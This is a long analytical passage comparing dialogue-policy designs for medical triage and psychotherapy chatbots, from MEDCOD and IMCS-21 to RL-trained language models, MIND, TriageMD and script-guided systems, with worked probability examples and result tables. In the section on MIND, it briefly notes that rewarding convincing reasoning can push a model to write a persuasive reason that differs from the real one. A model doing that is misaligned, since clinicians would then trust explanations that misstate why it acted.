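The expert system then picks its next questions on the assumption that appendicitis is unlikely. An investigator who reads the decision trace finds "target: abdominal pain; answer: no", and every step looks correct. The trace records what the policy chose, but the patient was answering a different question. MEDCOD's tracker keeps the text of earlier questions, so the investigator could find the mistake, but only by comparing each one with its code.

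The paper's examples include milder shifts in meaning. In one conversation, the fixed version asks about headaches that "come and go often", while the full version leaves out "often". Someone who gets a headache twice a year might answer the two questions differently. Given the unseen finding "slept through my alarm", the module asked "Did you miss your alarm?" at its usual setting. At a more random setting, it asked "Have you been having trouble sleeping?", which is nearly the opposite problem.

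Even an accurate paraphrase of a questionnaire item can change the answers. Golden and Aboujaoude point out that researchers validated standard questionnaires, such as the one used in Woebot's first trial, with fixed wording and a fixed order. If a language model rephrases the items, the scores may no longer mean the same thing.

A clinic could easily prevent most of this. Medical professionals had already approved varied questions for the 500 most frequent findings in MEDCOD's simulated cases, and the experts had written at least one question for each of the other findings. A program could choose randomly from those approved sentences and add a suitable phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that" in front. Patients would still get variety and some warmth, and a person would have checked every question. Because all 2,052 findings come with a written question, the system rarely needs the neural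 module's ability to word questions about findings it has never seen, though the researchers value the module partly for that ability. For a red-flag symptom such as fast breathing in a feverish child, the clinic should use the approved sentence every time.

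## Policies that learn which question to ask next

Some researchers have tried to replace a team of experts like MEDCOD's with a program that learns from recorded or simulated consultations which question to ask next. Many of these programs still keep a dialogue state and choose an explicit dialogue act, so much of the 2022 objection to end-to-end chatbots should not apply to them. How much still applies depends on whether anyone can tell why the program chooses one question over another.

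### The task as a decision problem

The patient has a condition $d$ that the system can't observe. The dialogue state $s_t$ has one entry for each of $N$ symptoms, set to 1 if the symptom is present, −1 if it is absent and 0 if that is not yet known. At each turn the system chooses one of $N + M$ actions, $a_t$. It can ask about one of the $N$ symptoms, or it can name one of $M$ conditions and end the consultation.

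A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Every action earns a reward $r$, a number that the developers define, such as 1 for a correct diagnosis and a small deduction for each question. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t, d)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the patients, their answers and the policy's random choices. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count less.

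With this set-up, nobody has to label the right question. If asking about fast breathing leads to better diagnoses, the policy can learn to ask about it every time, even if only a fifth of doctors did. However, training requires a patient who can answer whatever the policy asks, which in practice means a simulated one.

### One question about the feverish child

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-year-old with a fever and a cough has a 30% chance of pneumonia and a 70% chance of a cold. Fast breathing occurs in 60% of children with pneumonia and 5% of children with colds. If the parent answers yes, the probability of pneumonia becomes

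$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.18}{0.215} \approx 84\%$$

and if the parent answers no, it becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.12}{0.785} \approx 15\%$$

A policy has to compare this question with the alternatives. Suppose a correct diagnosis adds 1 to the policy's reward and each question subtracts 0.05. Suppose also that 60% of children with pneumonia and 80% of those with colds have a runny nose.

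| Plan | Correct diagnoses | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnose a cold at once | 70% | 0.70 |
| Ask about a runny nose, then diagnose | 70% | 0.65 |
| Ask about fast breathing, then diagnose | 84.5% | 0.795 |

The question about a runny nose is worthless here because a cold remains the likelier diagnosis whatever the parent answers. The policy therefore asks about breathing, and if the answer is yes, it leaves this trace:

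| Dialogue state | Estimate | Chosen act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fever: present. Cough: present. Fast breathing: not yet asked about | Pneumonia 30%, cold 70% | Ask about fast breathing |
| Fever: present. Cough: present. Fast breathing: present | Pneumonia 84%, cold 16% | Diagnose pneumonia |

This explanation is faithful if the program computes its choice from these figures. But it leaves out the reward, which can affect the choice as much as the medical facts do. Suppose the system must choose between advising rest and sending the child to a doctor, and its developers count a missed pneumonia as ten times worse than a needless visit. Referral is then the better choice whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Since the probability would still be 15% after a "no", the policy would refer the child without asking about breathing. A clinician who found this odd could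 read the whole trace without learning that the factor of ten was the reason.

### IMCS-21

Chen and colleagues, who raised the 2022 objection, also tested how well such policies work. Their corpus, IMCS-21, contains 4,116 consultations from a Chinese website where doctors advise patients. The consultations cover ten childhood illnesses, including colds, diarrhoea, jaundice and bronchopneumonia. They average 40 utterances each, compared with about three in the Chinese part of MedDialog.

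Medical students labelled every utterance with one of 16 dialogue acts, such as asking about a symptom or recommending a drug. They matched each symptom to one of 331 standard names and marked whether the child had it, didn't have it or might have it. Two students labelled each dialogue, and a third settled their disagreements.

In the policy test, a simple program simulated the patient. The policy received the symptoms from the parent's opening message and could then ask up to ten questions. For each question, it sent the name of a symptom and got back the students' label, so neither program had to understand or write sentences. Chen and colleagues compared five policies from earlier research and trained a classifier that received every labelled symptom at once.

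| System | Hidden symptoms found | Correct diagnoses | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 4.7% | 40.8% | 9.75 |
| KR-DQN | 27.9% | 48.5% | 6.75 |
| REFUEL | 26.2% | 50.5% | 5.50 |
| GAMP | 6.7% | 50.0% | 1.78 |
| HRL | 29.5% | 55.6% | 6.99 |
| Classifier with every symptom | all | 70.6% | – |

HRL, the best policy, groups the diseases and uses a master policy to choose which specialised policy asks the next question. It still missed seven in ten of the hidden symptoms, those that came up only after the opening message. GAMP diagnosed half the children correctly in fewer than two turns, so most of HRL's accuracy probably came from what the parents had volunteered.

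Better questions could have closed at most the 15-point gap between HRL and the classifier, unless the classifier improved too. The students were not told the diagnosis but named the right one in 84.7% of their reports. They had read the whole conversation, including the doctor's advice, and evidently found clues that are missing from a list of symptoms.

The simulated patient also has a serious flaw as a training tool. Its data cover only the symptoms that came up in the original consultation, and it answers "unknown" to questions about any others. If the doctor forgot to ask about fast breathing, a policy that does ask gets no information and no reward. The reward therefore favours the questions that doctors on the website happened to ask, which brings back some of the imitation that reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid.

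### When the state is wrong

A policy used with real parents would have to get its state from their sentences. Chen and colleagues tested this step separately with language models of the time. The models did well on individual symptoms, with F1 scores of about 90 out of 100. But they got the full set of symptoms exactly right in only about 37% of dialogues, because a dialogue mentions six or seven on average and a single error makes the set wrong.

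Recognising a mention of a symptom was also easier than telling whether the child had it. Among correctly recognised symptoms, the F1 score was about 80 for those that were present and at most 54 for those that were absent. A parent often denies a symptom by saying only "no", which can't be interpreted without the doctor's question.

Such errors weaken the evidence in every trace. Suppose the understanding step reverses one answer in ten about fast breathing. It then records a "yes" for 58% of children with pneumonia and 14% of those with colds, and the probability of pneumonia after a recorded "yes" is

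$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.58}{0.3 \times 0.58 + 0.7 \times 0.14} \approx 64\%$$

A probability of 84% in a log would be 20 points too high, even though every medical figure in the log is right. Current language models surely make fewer of these mistakes than the models of 2022, but a clinic would need to know the error rate before trusting the percentages.

### VRBot

Labelling consultations as in IMCS-21 requires medical training and is expensive. VRBot, the system in *Semi-Supervised Variational Reasoning for Medical Dialogue Generation*, can learn from unlabelled consultations. It treats the patient's state and the doctor's action as hidden variables and infers them from the dialogue text.

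In VRBot, the state $S_t$ is a string of ten words, such as the names of symptoms and drugs. The action $A_t$ consists of a category (ask about symptoms, diagnose, prescribe or chat) and three keywords. A text generator writes the reply $R_t$ from the state, the action and the recent conversation.

During training, one pair of networks guesses the state and action from the conversation so far. Another pair makes the same guesses with the doctor's actual reply in view. If the doctor wrote "take loratadine", the networks that see the reply can easily infer that the action was to prescribe loratadine, and the others learn to make that guess without the reply. If $c_t$ is the conversation, training maximises

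$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(R_t \mid c_t, S_t, A_t)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(S_t)\,\|\,p(S_t)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(A_t)\,\|\,p(A_t)\big)$$

$q$ stands for the guesses made with access to the doctor's reply and $p$ for those made without it. The first term is high when the state and action help to reconstruct the reply. The KL terms measure how much the two sets of guesses differ. When VRBot talks to a patient, it uses only the networks that don't need the reply.

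The explicit state and action variables improved the replies. On KaMed, a collection of more than 60,000 unlabelled consultations, VRBot scored 21.5 out of 100 for using the same medical terms as the doctor. Removing the state lowered the score to 15.1, and removing the action lowered it to 18.3. Three annotators from a hospital rated the medical correctness of VRBot's replies at 2.96 out of 5, against 1.88 for the better of two earlier systems. On a smaller, labelled collection, VRBot scored 24.9 with a tenth of the labels and 26.7 with all of them, so the other nine tenths added only 1.8 points.

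But training without labels doesn't ensure that the "patient state" describes the patient. It favours any ten words that help to predict the reply. In the paper's example, a 19-year-old woman has an itchy, runny nose after running. The doctor asks whether she sneezes or has a stuffy nose, and she answers "Um" and describes a dry, uncomfortable nose. VRBot's state then reads "allergic rhinitis, stuffy nose, sneezing". The entries aren't marked as present or absent, so a clinician can't tell whether VRBot processed "Um" as a yes or just copied the doctor's words.

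VRBot next chose to prescribe Nasonex, a nasal spray, and montelukast, an allergy drug. It can display a link in its knowledge graph from allergic rhinitis to montelukast, with a weight of 0.09. The graph also links the disease to cetirizine, with a weight of 0.04, and to dexamethasone, with 0.02. The link shows that montelukast was a candidate because it treats the disease, but the other two drugs also treat it, and the link doesn't show why the network gave montelukast a higher weight. The real doctor had recommended loratadine and rinsing the nose.

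The researchers compared explanations from VRBot and an earlier system by hand for 50 dialogues. VRBot's explanations won in 22 dialogues (44%) and the earlier system's in 8 (16%). This comparison tests whether the explanations are plausible, not whether they are faithful.

### An agent with two reasons for asking

In *“My nose is running.” “Are you also coughing?”*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) object that earlier policies handle all $N + M$ actions with one opaque network, which picks a symptom to ask about or a disease to diagnose in a single step. They argue that doctors ask about a symptom because they suspect a disease. Their system, BR-Agent, therefore estimates which diseases are likely before it chooses a question.

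The estimate comes from a Bayesian network, which links diseases to symptoms by probabilities and updates them much as in the fever example. If the likeliest disease passes a set threshold, BR-Agent names it. Otherwise it picks a question for one of two purposes, to confirm its main suspicion or to tell similar diseases apart. In simplified form, the score of symptom $j$ is

$$\text{score}_j = \mu \sum_i P(D_i)\, C_{ij} + (1-\mu) \sum_i P(D_i)\, I_{ij}$$

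where $P(D_i)$ is the current probability of disease $i$. $C_{ij}$ is how often patients with that disease have the symptom, and $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between them, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. The weight $\mu$ sets the balance between the two purposes.

In one published example, BR-Agent's candidate diagnoses are hand-foot-and-mouth disease and an upper respiratory infection. Fever is common in both, so asking about it would do little to distinguish them. With $\mu$ set to 0.3, the system instead asks about herpes (here meaning blisters), which is rarer but typical of hand-foot-and-mouth disease. The answer is yes, and the system diagnoses hand-foot-and-mouth disease with 96% confidence.

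The readable design also performed better than the opaque ones on all three test collections.

| Collection | Dialogues | Diseases | Best earlier system | BR-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dxy | 527 | 5 | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Muzhi | 710 | 4 | 73% | 76% |
| GMD-12 | 2,374 | 12 | 72% | 82% |

When the researchers replaced the two tables of symptom scores with an ordinary neural network, accuracy on GMD-12 fell from 82% to 74%. When they also removed the Bayesian network, it fell to 65%. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, though the built-in structure probably helped the system learn from so few dialogues. Two clinical experts rated how reasonable the system's questions and diagnoses were, giving them 4.30 and 4.39 out of 5. The two comparison systems scored below 3, but the researchers had designed those themselves.

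BR-Agent comes closest among these systems to explaining its choice of questions, but the explanation is incomplete. A small neural network sets $\mu$, so the log can show that a question was meant to tell two diseases apart, but not why that took priority over confirming one. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the probabilities in the Bayesian network. A number that began as the frequency of a symptom in the records shifts to a value that earned more reward, but keeps its original label. Many other numbers stayed close to 0.5, which the researchers had entered as a guess where they had no data, and a doctor would be mistaken to read them as medical estimates.

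The simulated patients are unrealistic too. In another printed case, BR-Agent raises its estimated probability of pneumonia from 49% to 97% after asking about lung rales, a crackling that a doctor hears through a stethoscope and that a parent at home couldn't report.

### Language models that practise on simulated patients

Since 2025, researchers have mostly trained whole language models to ask the questions. The patient's condition is still hidden and the model is still trained with a reward, but the action is now any sentence the model can write. The state is usually just the conversation, with no separate record.

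Their simulated patients are much better at conversation than a table of labels, and developers can make them withhold facts. In one of Liévin and colleagues' cases, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug only if the model asks directly. It is lisinopril, which caused the swelling. In the printed consultation, the trained model asks, gets the name and sends her to emergency care.

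Developers have to make many decisions when they design a reward like the one in that project. It gives three ninths of the main score to the quality of the management plan, two ninths to the diagnosis and one ninth each to history-taking, communication, documentation and style. In the cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the model loses 3 points for missing a red-flag symptom, as much as the entire main score. A deduction for length begins at 30 turns and reaches a full point at 40. Without it, the model went through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

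After training, the model missed a red flag in 31.5% of these difficult cases, down from 45.5%, and left out a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. Training improved both rates, but a clinic still couldn't accept either. If such a model fails to ask about fast breathing, the transcript won't show whether the reason was medical or whether training had taught the model to finish before turn 30.

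The psychiatric interviewer in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* has similar trouble. In 127 simulated interviews, the share that missed at least one critical topic fell from 96.9% to 60.6% after training. This measure is strict, because a single omission from a long checklist counts as a failure. In 256 cases designed to provoke failures, the trained model underrated the urgency of a crisis in 12.9%, down from 30.5% before training. In these cases, the simulated patient had typically hidden the crisis behind physical complaints.

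This project also tested how far simulated patients can be trusted. The trained model's interviews had a median length of 60 turns when psychiatrists played the patients, but only 16 with simulated patients in the same cases. Training helped in both settings, but the improvement in a simulated case barely predicted the improvement in the same case with a psychiatrist (a correlation of 0.09). Simulated patients evidently work for training a model, but much less well for measuring where it has become safe.

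### Credit for questions never asked

If a consultation of ten questions ends in a wrong diagnosis, a reward based only on the diagnosis doesn't show which question was bad. The standard method, GRPO, has the model hold many consultations about the same case and reinforces everything it did in those that scored above the group's average, including asking useless questions. *ATPO* (2026), which explores several possible continuations of a conversation, describes earlier attempts to assign rewards more precisely. One of them, ProMed, rewards each question for the clinical information it brings in.

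*PCQC* extends this to questions the model never put to the patient. At a given point in the conversation, the model proposes four questions. A second model, which can read the full case, answers all four. A third then estimates the probability $u_i$ of the correct diagnosis after each answer, and question $i$ receives the credit

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \bar{u}}{\sigma_u}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the four probabilities and $\sigma_u$ their standard deviation. Only one of the questions continues the conversation, but the model learns from all of them.

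Suppose the feverish child has pneumonia and is breathing fast. If asking about breathing raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.84 and three other questions leave it at 0.35, 0.31 and 0.30, the credits are about 1.5, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to ask about breathing.

The method credits a question according to the answer it received. In a child who has pneumonia without fast breathing, the answer "no" lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis from 30% to 15%, so the question gets negative credit even though it was sensible. Over many children, the gains outweigh such losses. With the figures of the fever example, asking about breathing raises the average probability of the true condition from 58% to 74%. But the credit for any single question doesn't measure its medical value and shouldn't be read as the reason for asking it.

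On four sets of cases, PCQC diagnosed 63.1% correctly, compared with 58.7% for GRPO and 58.9% for ATPO. It also asked only 1.5 questions per case, compared with 2.3 for GRPO, although the rules allowed up to nine. The cases come largely from medical exams, and the model can see the answer options from the start, so one or two questions are often enough to choose among them. A reward of this kind gives the model no reason to ask about a rare danger that would hardly ever change the answer. PCQC is good evidence that models can learn to pick informative questions, but a policy for feverish children also has to ask some that are usually uninformative.

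### MIND and its written state

Some researchers have put an explicit state back into the language model. *MIND* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for psychiatric screening that writes down, at every turn, what the patient has reported, which diagnostic criteria it still has to check and which conditions remain possible. The system then searches a bank of notes on earlier consultations and adds relevant ones, each with a reliability score. The policy reads this record before choosing a question, and the program that computes the reward reads it too.

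The MIND experiments used 1,600 Chinese psychiatric records, 400 of them for testing, and four categories: depression, anxiety, a mixture of both, and other conditions. MIND chose the right category in 69.0% of cases with one simulated patient and 59.8% with a more difficult one. The best earlier system was right in 60.2% and 52.5% of cases.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to sharing one state between the policy and the reward. Their comparison, in which all versions use the same underlying model and training method, supports this explanation less strongly than they suggest.

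| What the policy and the reward use | Standard patient | Difficult patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The raw conversation | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| The conversation and retrieved notes | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| The same, with the policy's input laid out under headings | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| The explicit state, for both policy and reward | 68.2% | 59.0% |

Adding the retrieved notes gives the largest single gain, 2.6 points with either patient. Sharing the state adds 1.5 and 1.8 points to the version with headings, which amounts to six or seven patients out of 400. The explicit state probably helps a little and clearly doesn't hurt, which matters if a clinic wants one for other reasons.

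MIND's record is a much richer explanation than VRBot's ten words. Two medically trained annotators checked the record for 100 turns and found 77.4% of the fields fully correct. But the policy also receives the raw conversation, so its questions need not depend on the record. If the record marks a criterion "unresolved" and the policy then asks about it, this suggests but does not prove that the record led to the question.

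MIND also writes out its reasoning before each question, and another model scores this text for how well it analyses the symptoms, weighs alternatives and justifies the choice. *Doctor-R1* (2025), an earlier model trained to question patients, likewise has an evaluator that reviews the internal reasoning together with the answer. The reasoning seems to improve MIND's accuracy, which fell from 69.0% to 61.5% without it. But because the reward is for convincing reasons, if the real cause of a question is a habit picked up in training, the model has an incentive to write a different reason that a psychiatrist would find more convincing.

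### Enforcing a rule without knowing the reason

With a learned policy, it is therefore much easier to see which act the system chose than why it chose it. An engineer using a policy like HRL can see the complete state and the chosen symptom, but the preference for that symptom over 330 others is encoded in the weights of a network. The engineer can still experiment, because each of the 331 entries in the state has only a few possible values. A program can change the entries one at a time and list every change that would have led to a different question. Nobody could test free text this exhaustively, because a parent could phrase a message in too many ways.

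A clinic can also control such a policy without understanding it. Because the possible acts form a fixed list, a program can remove some of them before the policy chooses:

$$\pi_{\text{rule}}(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Here $m(s,a)$ is 0 for an act that the clinic forbids in state $s$ and 1 for any other. If $m(s,a)$ is 0 for every diagnosis while fast breathing is still "not yet asked about", the policy can't reach a diagnosis without asking about it, whatever its network computes. This guarantee holds only if the state is accurate, since a system that wrongly records the question as answered will skip it.

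A language model that writes its own questions has no such list. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* describes such a model and recommends that systems like it use explicit checklists to track the state of the interview and prevent it from ending until the model has covered the mandatory safety topics.

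## Language models that follow a written script

Experts can also write such a checklist first and have a language model use it to guide the conversation. They describe in ordinary language what a consultation has to cover and in what order, and the model receives this text along with the patient's messages. Nobody has to train a policy, or write every message in advance as Woebot's designers did. But whether the model follows the rules depends on how it interprets them, so a clinic has to check how often it does.

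Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller (2024), in *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents*, propose a design of this kind for psychotherapy. They point out that human therapists already work from treatment manuals, which serve much the same purpose as a prompt. Each section of their script contains several tasks and a rule for where to go next. In the first section, the chatbot has to welcome the patient, ask what name they prefer and answer any questions. In the second, it asks how the patient is doing, then offers a choice between talking about the problem (section 3) and learning an exercise (section 4). A psychologist can write and revise the script without programming.

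The system takes up to three steps at every turn:

1. It judges whether the chatbot has completed the current section.
2. If so, it picks the next section according to the script.
3. It writes the reply, following the instructions for the current section.

The model gets a whole section of the script at a time so it can reorder the tasks, skip one that the patient has already dealt with, or follow a digression and come back. This would help if a parent mentioned halfway through that their son hadn't had a wet nappy since yesterday. The log is less detailed as a result, and shows how far the conversation got but not what the patient said. If a section on danger signs contained questions about breathing, drinking and rashes, the log could read "danger signs: completed" without showing whether the chatbot had asked all three.

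### One model or three

Wasenmüller and his co-authors built two versions with GPT-4o-mini. In one, a single model judged whether the current section was complete, picked the next section and wrote the reply, all in one output, with its judgments in notes hidden from the patient. In the other, separate copies of the model handled these three steps. Each version held 50 conversations with simulated patients based on five published cases of depression. The script had eight sections, adapted from a chatbot for stress during the COVID-19 pandemic. None covered emergencies, such as a patient mentioning suicide, because the researchers only wanted to test whether the technique works.

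| Measure | One model | Three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves to a new section that the script allows | 86.8% | 94.2% |
| Coherent replies after a move | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Sections really complete when the system judged them complete | 45.5% | 35.7% |

The version with three models kept to the script better but conversed less smoothly. The researchers think that new instructions from outside the writing model made its replies less connected to what the patient had just said. In one example, a patient called Nancy says she has no questions about the service. The chatbot replies that it's glad she found that helpful and asks how she is feeling, which it had already asked in its first message.

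Wasenmüller and colleagues doubt the judgments in the last row, which imply that both versions usually moved on too early. These judgments came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. When the researchers read the conversations, they found no clear failures. GPT-4o's usual reason was that the chatbot didn't ask whether the patient had more questions, or didn't wait for the patient to confirm a summary. In most cases the chatbot had departed slightly from its instructions to respond to the patient. The researchers therefore don't conclude that one model completes sections more reliably than three.

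Their doubts are reasonable for this script, where most omissions would do little harm. But they don't report how many omissions were harmless and how many were serious, and in a consultation about a feverish child, the same fault could lead the model to move on from the section on danger signs without asking about breathing. A clinic would need a separate completion figure for each mandatory question.

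The researchers also have an interest in the result. Wasenmüller co-founded and directs Aury, which develops a chatbot for mental health support. Hilbert and Benzmüller advise the company, and Hilbert holds virtual stock options. They disclose this in the paper, and the results are hardly favorable to their design. Still, no human patient or independent clinician took part in the tests.

### When the patient wants to stop

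The conversations averaged nearly six moves between sections, so the percentages in the table correspond to roughly 39 forbidden moves in 50 conversations with one model and 17 with three. In more than 80% of these moves, the chatbot went from the section that offers a choice of exercises straight to the section that ends the session, although the script allowed it to continue only to one of the three exercises. Almost every time, the simulated patient had said that none of the exercises appealed to them or that they wanted to stop.

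The experts' script had no rule for a refusal. To obey it, the chatbot would have had to keep offering exercises to someone who had turned them all down, or begin one anyway. That would have raised the compliance figure, but a psychologist probably wouldn't want it. The obvious fix is to let the chatbot move to the ending when a patient declines every exercise or asks to stop. If the 80% applies to both versions, this rule would raise compliance to at least 97% with one model and nearly 99% with three, without changing what the chatbot does. A compliance figure therefore depends on the quality of the script as well as on the model.

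Other departures from the script would be dangerous. Suppose the parent writes "thanks, I have to go" before the chatbot has asked about breathing. A polite goodbye would respect the parent's wish but leave out the most important question. The script could require one last message that asks about breathing and explains when to call for help. In psychotherapy, the equivalent might be a question about suicidal thoughts before the session ends. Experts need to decide beforehand which rules a patient's wishes can override, because otherwise this depends on the model's output in each case.

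Once the clinic has decided which moves between sections to permit, it doesn't have to rely on the language model to follow those rules. Wasenmüller and colleagues call the script a "deterministic component", but between 6% and 13% of the moves broke its rules because a language model was applying them. With only eight sections, an ordinary program could check each proposed move against a table of permitted ones and reject the rest, just as a program can remove forbidden acts from a learned policy. The program still couldn't tell whether the chatbot had done everything in a section before leaving it.

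### Flowcharts that fix the next question

In a stricter design, a written flowchart rather than the model determines what comes next. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, which follows 100 flowcharts from a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011. Each chart leads through yes-or-no questions to advice such as seeing a doctor. A language model finds the right chart for the patient's complaint, interprets each answer and phrases the next question. The system consults the charts in a database as it runs, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* describes it as trained on them. A clinician who edits a chart changes the questions immediately.

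After each answer, the model fills in four fields: whether the answer is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether it means yes or no, and whether the patient sounds uncertain. For a patient with stomach pain who says "No, this is the first time" when asked about earlier episodes, it records an on-topic, definite no. If $n_t$ is the current question and $y_t$ the model's interpretation, the next question is

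$$n_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \delta(n_t, y_t) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is a definite yes or no} \\ n_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is the published chart. This is Woebot's decision tree with a language model to read the answers, plus the option of staying put. When an answer is unclear, the system asks the patient to confirm it. A parent who types "a bit quick, maybe" should therefore get a second question about breathing instead of ending up on the wrong branch. In tests with deliberately vague answers, the system held back in 76% of cases and made a wrong move in only 0.3%.

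Liu and colleagues tested this step on 37,200 answers written by four language models, and the system handled 99.1% of them acceptably. Short answers led to wrong moves more often (1.9%) than detailed ones (0.35%). One of the four models often wrote an unclear reply when asked for a brief yes, so some of these errors may come from the test material.

The 99.1% accuracy is for single answers. If errors are independent, the system interprets five answers in a row correctly in 95.6% of consultations and ten in 91.4%. It also has to start with the right chart, which it found for 84.7% of 2,000 simulated opening messages. It would therefore find the right chart and follow it correctly for five questions in about 81% of consultations. The share of good advice could be higher, because two charts may lead to the same recommendation. It could also be lower, because the models that wrote the opening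 messages were given the description of the correct chart, which real patients haven't read.

One common reason for choosing the wrong chart was an opening message that mentioned related symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The same problem could arise for a child with a fever and a cough, and the question about breathing might be in only one of the two charts. The right chart was among the three closest matches 95.3% of the time, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients all three. But this leaves part of the triage to the patient, who may not know which symptom matters more. A clinic could instead ask a few questions about danger signs before choosing a chart.

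TriageMD's 99% isn't comparable with ChatGPT Health's results on emergencies, because Liu and colleagues checked only whether TriageMD followed a chart and assumed the chart was right. They didn't test it on real patients, and it can't yet detect or recover from its own mistakes.

The design does offer an unusually clear record. A clinician can see every question, how the system interpreted the answer and which line of the chart it followed. This explanation is faithful because nothing else determines the next question. However, the system gets only a narrow view of the patient because the charts accept only yes or no. A parent's remark about dry nappies, for example, would count as off topic.

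### A rule tree that tracks what is missing

A doctor taking a history can usually ask about smoking before or after family illnesses, as long as both come up, but a flowchart prescribes one order. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) represents this flexibility with a rule tree. Its system, CoRPS-Dial, generates artificial consultations about coronary heart disease by having one language model play the doctor and another the patient. Other developers can use these consultations to train chatbots.

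Each node of the tree is something to ask about, and the links show which questions depend on others and which have priority. The researchers took the mandatory items from clinical guidelines, under headings such as present illness, past history and family history. They then added optional branches based on common follow-up questions from 256 recorded consultations at a hospital's cardiology department. For example, a question about whether pain spreads to the arm might become available only after the patient reports chest pain.

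The dialogue state consists of the conversation so far and a record of which nodes are complete. A script divided into whole sections lacks this item-by-item record. At every turn, the doctor model picks an available node, preferring those that are mandatory, high-risk or needed before other questions, and phrases the question. The consultation ends when it has covered all the mandatory nodes or meets a stopping rule from the guidelines. A fever consultation built this way couldn't end normally until the node on fast breathing was complete, as long as the record was accurate.

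To test the tree, the researchers also ran a version that gave the doctor model only the plain list of topics. Its consultations took 18 turns instead of 44, and human raters scored them 7.6 out of 10 for following the clinical process, against 9.4 with the tree. Part of that gap arises because the score rewards covering the tree's mandatory nodes. In a separate comparison with real consultations, three experts gave the real ones between 9.7 and 10 on each criterion and the generated ones between 7.5 and 8.5. A language model used as a judge scored the two almost equally. In Wasenmüller's experiment the automatic judge was stricter than the people who read the conversations, so such judges can evidently be too lenient or too strict.

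CoRPS-Dial produced 9,714 consultations, and the researchers trained three language models on a mixture of these and the real ones.

| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Repeated questions before | Repeated questions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.5% | 46.8% | 79.6% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 36.2% | 23.2% | 27.5% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 29.3% | 44.7% | 30.6% | 7.6% |

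Two models improved considerably and one got much worse. More important for the dispute about dialogue policies, even the best model reached less than half of full coverage, although the tree had steered the generated consultations through every mandatory item. The 14-billion-parameter model ended only 0.5% of its consultations. A tree can enforce a rule while it runs, but a model trained on the resulting transcripts learns only to imitate them. Larger models than these would surely do better. Li and colleagues say that neither the data nor the models are meant for clinical decisions without professional oversight.

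### The same script as training data and as instructions

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Fifteen people with degrees in psychology scripted 1,876 utterances on 26 topics for conversations that encourage physical activity. They drew on CBT and motivational interviewing, which uses questions and reflections to bring out a person's own reasons for change. The researchers built four chatbots. One followed the script rigidly, and the other three ran on GPT-4o. Of these three, the first was given only the topic, the second was fine-tuned on the script, and the third received the script in its prompt, with a limited set of valid next moves at each turn.

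In a 30-minute online session, 43 people tried all four in varying order and rated each on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Experts' questions asked | Empathy | Resemblance to motivational interviewing | Motivation to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 2.53 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4o, topic only | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the script | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
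| GPT-4o, script in the prompt | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

The unguided model had never seen the questions, so its 12.6% isn't really a failure. The last two rows are more informative because they compare two uses of the same script. GPT-4o asked 70% of the questions when the script served as training data and 96% when it served as instructions. This fits the result with CoRPS-Dial and suggests that developers who have a good script should give it to the model directly.

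The prompted chatbot also got better ratings than the rule-based one, by 0.52 standard deviations for empathy, 0.57 for resemblance to motivational interviewing and 0.51 for motivation. The two did not differ significantly in usability or in the bond people felt with them. One participant liked that the prompted chatbot could answer a specific question and then return to the earlier conversation, which a rigid script can't do. The study has considerable limits, since most participants were under 35 and they rated a single short session. The researchers also compared eight measures, so one or two of the weaker differences could be due to chance, and they did not assess whether the advice was safe.

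### Writing less of the script

Writing 1,876 utterances takes experts a lot of time, so Sun and colleagues also tried a version that requires less expert writing. At each turn, one model chooses whether to ask a question, reflect what the person has said, or give advice. A second model then writes the reply. It must rephrase something the experts wrote when it asks a question or gives advice, but it composes reflections freely. This version needs only the experts' 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice, or 37.5% of the original utterances, and no map of how the conversation branches.

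The first model is a dialogue policy with three acts, and its choice of act can be logged. On one collection of recorded sessions, its choice of strategy matched the therapist's 50% of the time with GPT-4 and 64% with a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The researchers consider this acceptable because several strategies may suit the same moment. That is reasonable for a conversation about exercise, but a required question about a red-flag symptom can't depend on whether the policy chooses "ask".

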